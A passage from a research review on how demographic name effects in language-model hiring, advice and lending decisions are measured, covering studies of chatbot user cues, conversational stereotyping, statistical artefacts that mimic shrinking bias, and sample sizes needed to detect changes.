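The medical results are a weak guide to decisions about loans, benefits or court cases. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant name effects in lending, but they did not compare short and long versions of the same credit file, so their result doesn't show whether more financial detail would shrink a name effect or reveal one. Tests that vary the length of credit, welfare or legal files should also vary how clearly the facts point to one decision, because labels mattered less in the medical experiments when the evidence was clearer.

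## What happens when the cue comes with a conversation?

A conversation can weaken the effect of an explicit demographic label, but it also adds other cues. When a chatbot has only a user's name, its advice usually differs little between groups on average. The topic and style of earlier messages can change the advice, and a few messages about stereotyped interests can lead a model to infer an identity the user never mentioned.

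In these tests, any name belongs to the chatbot's user, not to an applicant. The tests can show whether a chatbot would advise a user named Lakisha Washington to ask for a lower salary than it would advise one named Emily Walsh to ask for, but not whether an employer's model would select her for an interview.

### How does a chatbot get information about its user?

A demographic cue can reach a chatbot in three ways. The system may have the user's name in memory, the user may state a race or gender outright, or earlier messages may contain clues such as hobbies or dialect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) described how names reached OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its Memory feature saved facts from one chat for use in later ones, most commonly the user's name. Users could also write a profile of themselves, called Custom Instructions, or include their name in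 a message, for example by pasting in a résumé. Altogether, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats.

Eloundou and colleagues distinguish first-person fairness, which concerns the user, from third-person fairness, which concerns people the system ranks, such as job applicants. They point out that people may use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

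Results about fairness to the user may not apply to fairness to the person being assessed. A recruiter's assistant could have the recruiter's name in memory and Washington's name in a résumé. The recruiter's name is irrelevant to the decision, but Washington's is part of the file the model has to assess. Some users also want advice that reflects who they are, so a difference between groups of users is not always a fault.

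### Names in real chats

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT users sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and had six OpenAI models answer them while varying the user's first name. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

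Some pairs of responses will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the education answer and the man the engineering answer. The reverse will happen equally often, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

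In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all the models newer than GPT-3.5. For many everyday requests, a name can make little difference to the answer, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. Story-writing had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 and below 1% for the newer models. The quality of answers, including their accuracy, did not differ significantly between groups.

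The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's judgements correlated less strongly with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but 0.67 when GPT-4o compared answers for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o-mini produced about twice as many harmful gender stereotypes when the name was in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions. This might be because ChatGPT introduced Custom Instructions with a message telling the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

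Eloundou and colleagues tested only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. Their method also kept the message the same under every name, so it could not detect effects of the user's writing style or choice of topic. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that information other than names probably affects how the system treats users.

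### Do different cues for the same group agree?

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with three other cues. They started with 501 user questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. They varied details such as the city to get 14,440 questions, then added the cues to produce 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

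The names came from three published lists. Names and explicit labels each appeared in a line written to look like stored memory. For dialect, another model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. The dialogue histories were real chats between American volunteers and language models, taken from two public collections. The new question followed the old chat.

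Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to infer the user's race from the prompt. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges span results from the different name lists or chat collections.

| Cue | Example | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "User is a Black male" | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
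| First name | "User name is Tyrone" | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Dialogue history | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

The researchers calculated how far each cue moved the answer to each question from the answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern of effects. Names from different lists correlated almost perfectly (0.99), and dialogues from the two collections nearly as well (0.92). The correlation between names and explicit labels was 0.84. Dialogue had lower correlations with other kinds of cue, at about 0.7, and dialect had the lowest, at 0.49.

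The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. The shifts in answers for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 for the same group across different kinds of cue. Adding an old chat therefore changed the answers in much the same way whichever group the writer belonged to. The chats lengthened the prompts from an average of 42 words to 182 or 288 and made their tone much more positive. Either change could alter an answer without the model inferring anything about race.

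Average differences between Black and White users were generally close to zero with names and dialogue, and often larger with labels and dialect. Tonneau and colleagues found pairs of cues that produced differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race and eight of nine for gender. An audit using only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the racial difference 32.4% of the time, and on the direction of the gender difference 22.6% of the time.

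These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they ignore the size of the differences. In Llama's legal advice, the ratio of favourable answers for Black users to White users ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, depending on the cue. That counted as a reversal, although no cue gave Black users a noticeable advantage. GPT-5.2's legal advice is a better example of a reversal, with ratios from 0.959 to 1.024. If it answered yes to a third of White users, Black users would get a yes 1.4 percentage points less often with one cue and 0.8 points more often with another.

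The largest gap in the salary advice came from dialect. OLMo suggested salaries about 8% lower when the question was in African American English, even though it never inferred that the writer was Black. The baseline was the original question in standard English, so the rewording itself may have caused the gap. People who write in African American English would still get the lower suggestions.

When dialogue was the cue, the racial difference ran in the opposite direction from the one found with the majority of cues in five of the nine combinations. What the volunteers discussed may explain this. Each collection supplied only 100 chats per race, which the researchers reused across thousands of questions. In one collection, the compared chats began with the same first message, but in the other, the chats matched only in structure, such as the number of turns. A few unusual chats could therefore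 have skewed a whole group's average.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and reported much closer agreement, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused.

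Weeber and colleagues also counted how many of 24 combinations of task and characteristic showed a significant difference in answers between groups. Names in the system's instructions produced a significant difference in one combination, real chat histories in nine and explicit statements by the user in 20. Answers therefore seem to differ between groups more often with chat histories than with names. But the study used only five chats per group and did not control their topics, so topic may account for some of the nine differences.

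### Is a conversation less stereotyping than a profile?

The same personal details may have less effect when they are spread through a conversation. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, for each of 1,000 survey participants. In one condition, the model received no information about the person. In another, it received a profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent, but no name. In the third, it read a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, with the user's side written by GPT-5 from the same profile.

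The main measure was how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own answers to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. The equivalent rate for real people's answers is about 50%. The models averaged 66.2% with profiles and 43.8% with conversations, and the rate was lower with conversations in all seven.

A high rate could mean that a model gives everyone moderate answers. To check whether the groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the labels were irrelevant, the real rate should be similar to the shuffled rates. In five models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates for all six characteristics tested, including age and education. The researchers ran this test only on the profiles, so it doesn't show whether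 the pull that remained with conversations also depended on the group.

They also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, one of the two collections that Tonneau and colleagues used. All four models' answers were farther from the group's typical answers with the conversation than with a profile, although the difference for Llama-3.1-70B could be due to chance.

The instructions are another possible cause of the difference. With a profile, the prompt asked for a personalised response, but with a conversation it told the model to adopt the user's perspective. A test with shortened career conversations makes this explanation less likely for GPT-5.1:

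| Model | Profile | First turn only | First three turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

After one turn, GPT-5.1's answers were as close to the group's typical answers as they were with a profile, so the change of instructions alone probably had little effect. The table also shows that the effect of conversation length differed between models. GPT-5.1 changed abruptly after the third turn, DeepSeek-V3 changed from the start, and Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed.

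A model can move away from a group's typical answers without getting closer to the individual's. Suppose the typical answer on a ten-point scale is 5 and the person's own answer is 8. A model that answers 6 counts as stereotyping because it is closer to 5 than the person is, while a model that answers 1 does not, even though it is much further from the person's answer. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened. GPT-5.1's answers had an average correlation with people's real answers of 0.61 when it had a profile, 0.58 when it had no information, and 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the topic, when it had a conversation.

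The invented conversations had little chance of doing better, because GPT-5 wrote them from demographic profiles, and the opinions and interests in them did not come from the people whose answers the models had to predict. The real PRISM conversations contained individual detail, but their writers had not taken the survey, so the researchers had no survey answers from them to compare with the models' answers.

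Another measure is closer to a name effect. It divides how much a model's answers differ between groups by how much real people's answers do, so a ratio of 1 means the two differences are equal. The ratio averaged about 1.2 across the seven models with profiles and 0.8 with conversations, and it was lower with conversations in every model. This is reasonable evidence that a conversation separates groups less than a compact profile does. However, a further measure, the average pull towards the group's typical answers, was stronger with conversations in five of the seven models.

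### What do models infer from food and hobbies?

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested what happens to a stated identity as a conversation continues, whereas Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates and gave them to three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some conversations, the user began by stating an age, gender, race or social class. Six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed.

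The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no information about it. They then used the probe to estimate how the model represented the user later in the conversation.

Neutral topics made a stated identity harder to detect in some models but not in others. After six rounds, the probe still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time in Llama for all four characteristics, but in OLMo its accuracy for age fell to 67%.

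When users stated no identity, stereotyped topics changed how the probe classified them. After conversations about topics such as miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

Stereotyped topics could also override what users had said about themselves. For example, a man might say he is male and then ask about clothing design. In Llama, the probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma, it identified the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for several groups, including White and non-binary users.

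Asking the model directly rarely revealed these inferences. When users asked it to name their race, gender or another characteristic they had not stated, it named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed more. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user's "cultural festival" that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

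The probe may partly detect the topic itself, since a conversation about Asian food could activate the same internal pattern as an Asian user. The conversations also had six stereotyped topics in a row, and ordinary chats probably contain weaker cues. That would fit Tonneau and colleagues' finding that models almost never inferred from real dialogue that a user was Black. But they measured this by asking the models, and Neplenbroek and colleagues' results suggest that models can make inferences they don't report when asked.

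The inference was easier to correct when the user had stated an identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity towards the stated group, which largely restored the stated identity. When users had stated no identity, the researchers shifted the activity towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in response to indirect requests.

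A stated identity may lose influence during neutral conversation, and stereotyped conversation can override it, at least in small models. But the most consistent effect of a conversation is to add other cues, since every message has a topic and a style that can influence the answer. A test that changed only the name would miss those cues, just as it misses the other clues in a résumé.

None of these experiments placed a conversation before a decision about a named applicant. A researcher could test whether half an hour of discussion with a recruiter weakens the effect of Washington's name by putting the same discussion before her résumé and before an identical one under Emily Walsh's name. The experiment would also need a version with no discussion and, as in a test of longer résumés, one with irrelevant text of the same length.

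## When is apparent shrinkage only an artefact of measurement?

A measured name effect can fall as a prompt gets longer even though the model responds to the name as strongly as before. The extra material may make almost every decision easy, repeat what the name already signals, or make the model's answers less noisy. A study can separate these artefacts from real shrinkage only if it is designed to do so and uses several thousand pairs of applications.

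### Decisions with no room to change

Percentage-point gaps narrow as acceptance rates approach 0% or 100%. Morla and colleagues wrote strong, borderline and weak hiring profiles for AgentFairBench. Their main model, Claude Haiku, advanced 99.3% of the strong profiles, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the weak ones. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds would raise the borderline applicants' rate by 5 percentage points, but the strong applicants' rate by only about 0.1. If a full résumé turned borderline applicants into obviously strong ones, the gap would therefore fall about forty-fold without any change in the name's effect on the log-odds.

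Converting the results to log-odds corrects the scale, but the estimate is still imprecise when few applications are rejected. With 1,000 separate applications per group and an acceptance rate of 99.3%, the comparison depends on about seven rejections in each group. The standard error of the log-odds gap, the typical size of its random error, would be about 0.54, compared with 0.09 at an acceptance rate of 50%. At the 99.3% rate, a shift of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from random error.

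Because acceptance rates differ between models, the same file can leave room for a name effect in one model and none in another. Claude Haiku approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applications, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0%. Researchers therefore need to check the acceptance rate for every model at every level of context.

Yes-or-no answers can hide large changes in a model's assessment. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Adding three preferred qualifications instead raised it to 81.2. Yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time, probably because their average scores were above 53, the cut-off that best matched its yes-or-no decisions. A name that changed the score by only one or two points would probably not have changed the decision either.

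The pattern held across jobs. In 39 of 56 job-model pairs, scores showed that the model weighted required qualifications unequally, but yes-or-no decisions showed this in only 15.

Suppose one name always adds 2 points to an applicant's score compared with another, on a hundred-point scale. The name will change the decision only for applicants within 2 points of the cut-off. If 10% of applicants are that close with a sparse prompt and 2% with a full résumé, the gap in interview rates falls from 10 percentage points to 2. Fewer applicants then lose an interview over their name, but the model is as sensitive to the name as before, and the gap could widen again if the employer moved the cut-off to a score near which more applicants fall.

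A model that can't assess applicants may also appear unbiased. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for bias and then checked whether they could recognise a mismatch between a résumé and a job. Several that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. If a long file makes a model unable to assess applicants, its name effect could disappear too.

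### A name the model no longer uses

A model may make little use of a name that appears once at the top of a long file. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests that length alone is not the main reason. In its experiments, a model had to look up a value in texts of 512 to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The text around the answer was either neutral material or statements in the same format. At equal length, the loss in performance depended on what the surrounding text contained and how much of the model's attention stayed on the answer. A single statement giving a conflicting value for the same item multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

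Looking up a value is much simpler than judging an applicant, so the result may not carry over to names. But a full file often contains other people's names, such as those of referees, former managers and other applicants. Pages of neutral text may therefore be too weak a control for such a file, and a better one would also include irrelevant passages that mention other people.

If a working system uses the same crowded file, its name effect really is smaller, but this doesn't show that the applicant's qualifications displaced a stereotype. The name may have had little influence only because the file contained so much other text, and it could regain that influence as soon as a reference letter or a recruiter's question repeated it. If the qualifications had displaced the stereotype, the effect should stay small even when the name becomes more prominent.

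### Other cues for the same group

A résumé can make a name redundant by revealing the same group membership in another way. Suppose a model takes up to 10 points off an applicant's score, in proportion to the probability it assigns to the applicant being Black. From the name alone, it assigns a probability of 90% for Lakisha Washington and 10% for Emily Walsh, so the name effect is 8 points.

If both résumés also list membership of a historically Black sorority, and this multiplies the odds that the applicant is Black by 50, the probabilities rise to 99.8% for Washington and 84.7% for Walsh. The name effect falls to 1.5 points. Washington still loses almost the full 10 points, and the measured effect is smaller only because the model now penalises the copy with Walsh's name too.

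In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the study of Singaporean résumés without names, Tan and colleagues measured how much such cues reveal. They wrote 100 résumés and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with either men or women, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the unmarked originals.

The 18 models identified the intended groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed one type of cue at a time and retested Gemini 3 Flash. It could identify ethnicity from languages alone, and its score fell to 0.13 without them. For gender, it scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four types of cue.

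These cues also affected outcomes. When models compared each marked résumé with its unmarked original, the added section helped every ethnic group, but not equally. In occupations not dominated by either gender, résumés with Chinese cues won 64.8% of comparisons on average and those with Indian cues won 58.0%, counting ties as half a win.

Some activities could suggest useful skills, so Tan and colleagues ran another test in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed. Those with Chinese-associated languages did best in all four models. The gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin, so the gap may not be purely a response to ethnicity.

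The cues were deliberately stereotyped, and ordinary résumés probably reveal less about an applicant's group. The experiment also didn't add names, so it can't show how much these cues would reduce a name effect. A researcher could find out by changing the name and the other cues separately. If changing the name alone has little effect but changing it together with the other cues has a large one, the model is still responding to the group.

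### Noise that looks like bias

Random errors inflate any average of absolute differences, as they did with Lukk's dollar gaps. If a name has no effect and the errors are normally distributed, the average absolute difference will still be about 0.8 times the standard error (exactly √(2/π)).

With a standard error of 2 points, a model that ignores names will therefore appear to have an average bias of 1.6 points. If a full file makes its answers steadier and reduces the standard error to 0.5, the apparent bias falls to 0.4, and the study would report a fourfold reduction even though the model was never biased.

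Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects all the common measures of disparity across groups that they examined. In one of their simulations, a classifier is equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in each. Chance alone would give the groups' measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. For the variance, the correction is simple:

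true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Researchers need a further correction if they calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their own data. Resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. In the simulation with equally accurate groups, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even when Lum and colleagues applied the simple correction to each resample. When they also subtracted the noise from resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

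The number of groups matters too. Morla and colleagues gave each profile to a model under names from six groups and measured the range, the highest score minus the lowest. In an earlier draft, they reported that this range was about 2.4 times as large as the difference between two identical requests, and they interpreted that as substantial disparity.

Almost all of the apparent shrinkage was an artefact. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of σ, two of them differ by 1.128σ on average. This equals the 0.8 standard errors given earlier, because the standard error of a difference between two scores is √2 × σ. The range of six scores averages 2.534σ, because six scores are more likely than two to include an unusually high or low one. Even if a model ignored names, its range across six scores would therefore average 2.25 times the difference between two.

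| Number of groups | Average range, in standard deviations | Ratio to a two-run difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.534 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model randomly accepts 10% of applications, it will give mixed decisions 18% of the time across two identical requests and 47% of the time across six.

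Morla and colleagues corrected the comparison by using repeated requests to estimate the range that noise alone would produce across six groups. They also ran a randomisation test, similar to Zhong and colleagues' permutation test except that it shuffles the group labels within each profile.

They applied both methods to three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, in 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. The randomisation test found a significant effect in four combinations, all in hiring. In all four, names associated with White men had the lowest average score, less than 3 points below the highest group's. None of the lending or triage results was significant.

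The range missed all four of these effects because none was large enough to widen it beyond noise. In two other combinations, both with Llama, the range was wider than noise would explain, but no group consistently scored higher or lower. A range is therefore a poor measure of whether context shrinks a name effect.

The randomisation test for the hiring result shows that the group labels mattered, but it doesn't establish which group was really lowest. In one combination that narrowly missed significance, names associated with Black men were lowest, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 4.54 points, the largest in the study.

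### Is the school counselling result only noise?

Adamczyk and colleagues found that the average size of the difference between labelled and unlabelled students fell from 0.19 with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete metrics. They did not report a correction for noise, but their significance tests allow a rough one. In the prompts that gave only a label, a difference of 0.36 was significant at the 1% level and one of 0.37 at the 0.1% level. This implies a standard error of about 0.1, so noise alone would produce differences with an average size of about 0.08.

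The 0.07 that remained with concrete metrics could therefore be entirely noise. But noise can't explain the 0.19, because the standard error would have to be about 0.24. A difference of 0.50 would then be only about two standard errors from zero, yet Adamczyk and colleagues report that a difference of that size, with vague negative descriptions, was significant at the 0.1% level.

If the true differences are also roughly normal, correcting for a standard error of 0.1 reduces the 0.19 to about 0.17. The corrected value for the concrete metrics is between zero and 0.07. Correcting for noise therefore makes the proportional reduction larger, if anything. The researchers repeated their requests for only one model, DeepSeek Chat, and only with the shortest prompts. Repeating them at every level of information would have made the estimate more reliable.

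The four-option answer format is a more plausible source of error. A grade average of 3.8 might push almost every college recommendation to the top option, leaving no room for a label to raise it. But the effect of the labels also shrank for students with average grades and attendance, whose recommendations should have had more room to move in both directions. The labels still had a large effect on DeepSeek Reasoner's answers, so it was possible to detect a large effect with four options. Much of the reduction is therefore probably real.

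### Significant in one prompt but not in the other

If a name effect is significant with a sparse prompt but not with a full file, it doesn't follow that context has removed the bias, though researchers sometimes conclude this. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned in 2006 that a change in significance is often not itself significant (abstract reproduced in *The significance of significance testing*, 2012).

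*It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which come from estimates only 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. Most researchers would nevertheless call the first strong evidence and dismiss the second.

Suppose the estimated name effect is 2.8 percentage points with a sparse prompt and 1.3 with a full résumé, each with a standard error of 1 point. The estimate falls by 1.5 points, but because both estimates are uncertain, the fall has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4.3 points to a rise of about 1.3, so the data are compatible with the effect disappearing, staying the same or growing.

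To establish shrinkage, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the effect of Black names in hiring changed between rating and ranking, and estimated a change of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledged that this interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk had reported, so they relied mainly on equivalence tests.

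### How many pairs would a study need?

Suppose a name changes the decision in 5% of pairs, with 3% favouring the White-named version and 2% the Black-named one. The gap is 1 percentage point. Score each pair as +1, −1 or 0, depending on which version the change favours. The average is 0.01 and the variance is 0.05 − 0.01², or 0.0499. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs:

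pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0499 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900

The 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%.

Detecting a 1-point difference between two independent gaps takes about 7,800 pairs at each level of context, because the variances of the two gaps add together. The total is about 15,600, four times as many as for a single gap. The numbers also grow with the share of discordant pairs:

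| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 1-point gap | Pairs needed at each level to detect a 1-point change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 5% | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Detecting a half-point change would take about four times as many pairs. Gao and colleagues' audit was unusually large, with 24,024 pairs per model. If they had run it at two levels of context, they could have reliably detected a change of about 0.7 points in GPT-5.4-mini, which gave different answers in one of every fourteen pairs.

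These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Thousands of requests built from a dozen résumés and a few names contain much less information than the same number of independent requests. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) made 5,400 requests in each run of a model to test how it judged start-up founders, but represented each of its six origin groups with only six names. The study acknowledges that this is a small number for comparing origins. If the effects of individual names vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the choice of names alone gives a comparison of two six-name groups a standard error of almost 0.6 points, which repeating the requests can't reduce.

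One safeguard is to average the results for each name before running the test. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which had about two billion data points, averaged the scores for each entity so its tests reflected the number of entities rather than the number of requests.

### A design that would measure shrinkage

A researcher could vary all five kinds of context in one experiment and combine each level with every level of the others:

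| Kind of context | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Individuating detail | Two vague sentences | Full résumé |
| Numeric anchor | None | Test score and pass mark |
| Employer and task context | Job title | Page about the firm |
| Other applicants | None | Three others, in a mixed set |
| Dialogue history | None | Earlier discussion with the recruiter |

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a smaller design of this type. It crossed features of invented freelancers with features of project descriptions, such as company size and whether the work was remote, and estimated how each project feature changed the weight Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to each freelancer feature.

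Five factors with two levels each make 32 versions of the prompt. A total of 15,600 pairs, or about 490 per version, could test whether a full résumé shrinks the name effect by 1 point on average, because 7,800 pairs would have the résumé and 7,800 wouldn't. The same pairs could test each of the other factors. Testing whether a page about the firm undoes the effect of the résumé would take about four times as many pairs, because it compares two changes in the name effect instead of two name effects.

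The model should give a yes-or-no decision and a score for every applicant in every version, including the mixed sets, so that the form of the answer doesn't change along with the context. Some of the shorter prompts should also be padded with irrelevant text, including other people's names, to match the length of the longer ones. Using the same résumés and names at both levels would cancel out some of the variation between them.

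Cost is not a serious obstacle. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. At that price, the 31,200 requests for 15,600 pairs would cost about $64, though full résumés and repeated requests would cost more.

Researchers need borderline applicants for every version of the prompt, because a résumé that is borderline in a simple prompt may clearly fail when the prompt describes a demanding employer. They should therefore use applicants with a wide range of qualifications and compare the name effect among those close to each version's cut-off. Tan and colleagues gave their invented candidates small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that the added cues could raise a score as well as lower it.

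The study also needs a planted disparity at every level of context, about as large as the effect it is meant to detect. AgentFairBench includes a simulated model that takes 25 points off applicants with Black women's names. Recovering such a large penalty confirms that the calculations work, but does little to show whether the benchmark could detect a difference of 2 points.

The researcher could test the whole procedure, not just the analysis, by instructing the model in a separate set of prompts to add 2 points for certain names. If the study recovered the full 2 points with sparse prompts but only half a point with full résumés, a similar fall in the natural name effect could be an artefact. Before correcting the result, the researcher would need to check whether the model had followed the instruction less closely in the longer prompt.

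Finally, the researcher should check that the model detected the name in the full prompt. Four models and a panel of ten people correctly identified the intended race of every name in AgentFairBench when the names were tested on their own, but a model could still miss a name in a long file. In a separate request, the researcher could give the model the complete prompt and ask for the applicant's name and likely gender and ethnicity. Asking the same question about a copy without the name would show whether the rest of the file already reveals the group.

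A correct answer would show that the model could identify the name and its associations, but not that it used them. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction for surnames, noting that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring people who have it. A wrong answer would be more informative. It would suggest that the name effect shrank because the model could no longer identify the name, rather than because it had found better evidence about the applicant.

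## How far do these tests predict what a deployed system will do?

A name-substitution test predicts the effect in a deployed system only if its applicants, prompt and cut-off resemble those of the system. Most published tests use a prompt that the researchers wrote and applicants they invented or took from elsewhere. These tests are therefore better evidence that a model can respond to names than of how many applicants lose an interview because of their name.

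One setting in which decisions shift consistently is enough to show that a model can respond to names. Measuring the size of the response in that setting takes more pairs. Predicting its size in a deployed system also takes information about the system, including who applies, what else the prompt contains and who reads the output. Karvonen and Marks, for example, showed that seven models could favour Black applicants and used one description of Meta to estimate by how much. They would have needed Meta's own prompt, applicants and cut-off to predict the effect on its real applicants.

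### An average over the cases the system meets

The name effect in a deployed system is an average. If s is the share of applications of a certain type and e is the name effect for that type, then:

average name effect = s₁ × e₁ + s₂ × e₂ + s₃ × e₃ + …

Suppose a name adds 0.2 to the log-odds of an interview for every applicant. An employer receives mostly clear-cut applications, and 15% are borderline:

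| Type of applicant | Share of applications | Interview rate without the advantage | Gain from the name, in points | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly weak | 60% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Borderline | 15% | 50% | 4.98 | 0.75 |
| Clearly strong | 25% | 99% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| All | 100% | 33% | | 0.92 |

Among 10,000 applicants, the name would make a difference of about 92 interviews, about 75 of them for borderline applicants. A test that used only borderline résumés would show a gap of 5 points, and one that used only strong résumés would show a gap of 0.2. Both results would be correct for the résumés tested, but neither would be a good estimate for this employer.

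The average also varies between employers. If 40% of applications were borderline and 35% clearly weak, the same model would have an average name effect of 2.1 points.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, most applications received the same decision under either name. For models released since 2024, the decisions differed in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, and some of those differences may have been noise. The candidates were invented, and the researchers sampled entry-level vacancies to match the companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. An employer that hires surgeons or senior accountants would have a different mix of vacancies.

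Predicting the effect in deployment also requires weighting names by how common they are among real applicants. Researchers usually choose names that strongly suggest one group, but many applicants have names that suggest a group only weakly. The average effect across all applicants is therefore probably smaller than the difference between Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh. Details about the employer can make the effect larger, as they did in the Meta prompt.

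### Do standard bias tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, found no significant correlation between three standard measures of gender bias and a model's behaviour in longer, more realistic writing tasks.

The standard tests measure a single word of output. In the stereotype test, the model reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to identify who "he" is. The test compares how likely the model is to answer correctly when the pronoun fits the stereotype and when it doesn't. The other two measures, skew and neutrality, use the next word after a fragment such as "accountant is". Skew is the probability of male words minus the probability of female words, averaged over occupations. Neutrality is the average of the absolute values of the same differences.

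For the realistic versions, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of fictional software users, and short paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns and calculated the same three measures.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) reported results for seven models. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every standard measure. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a size picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in about three.

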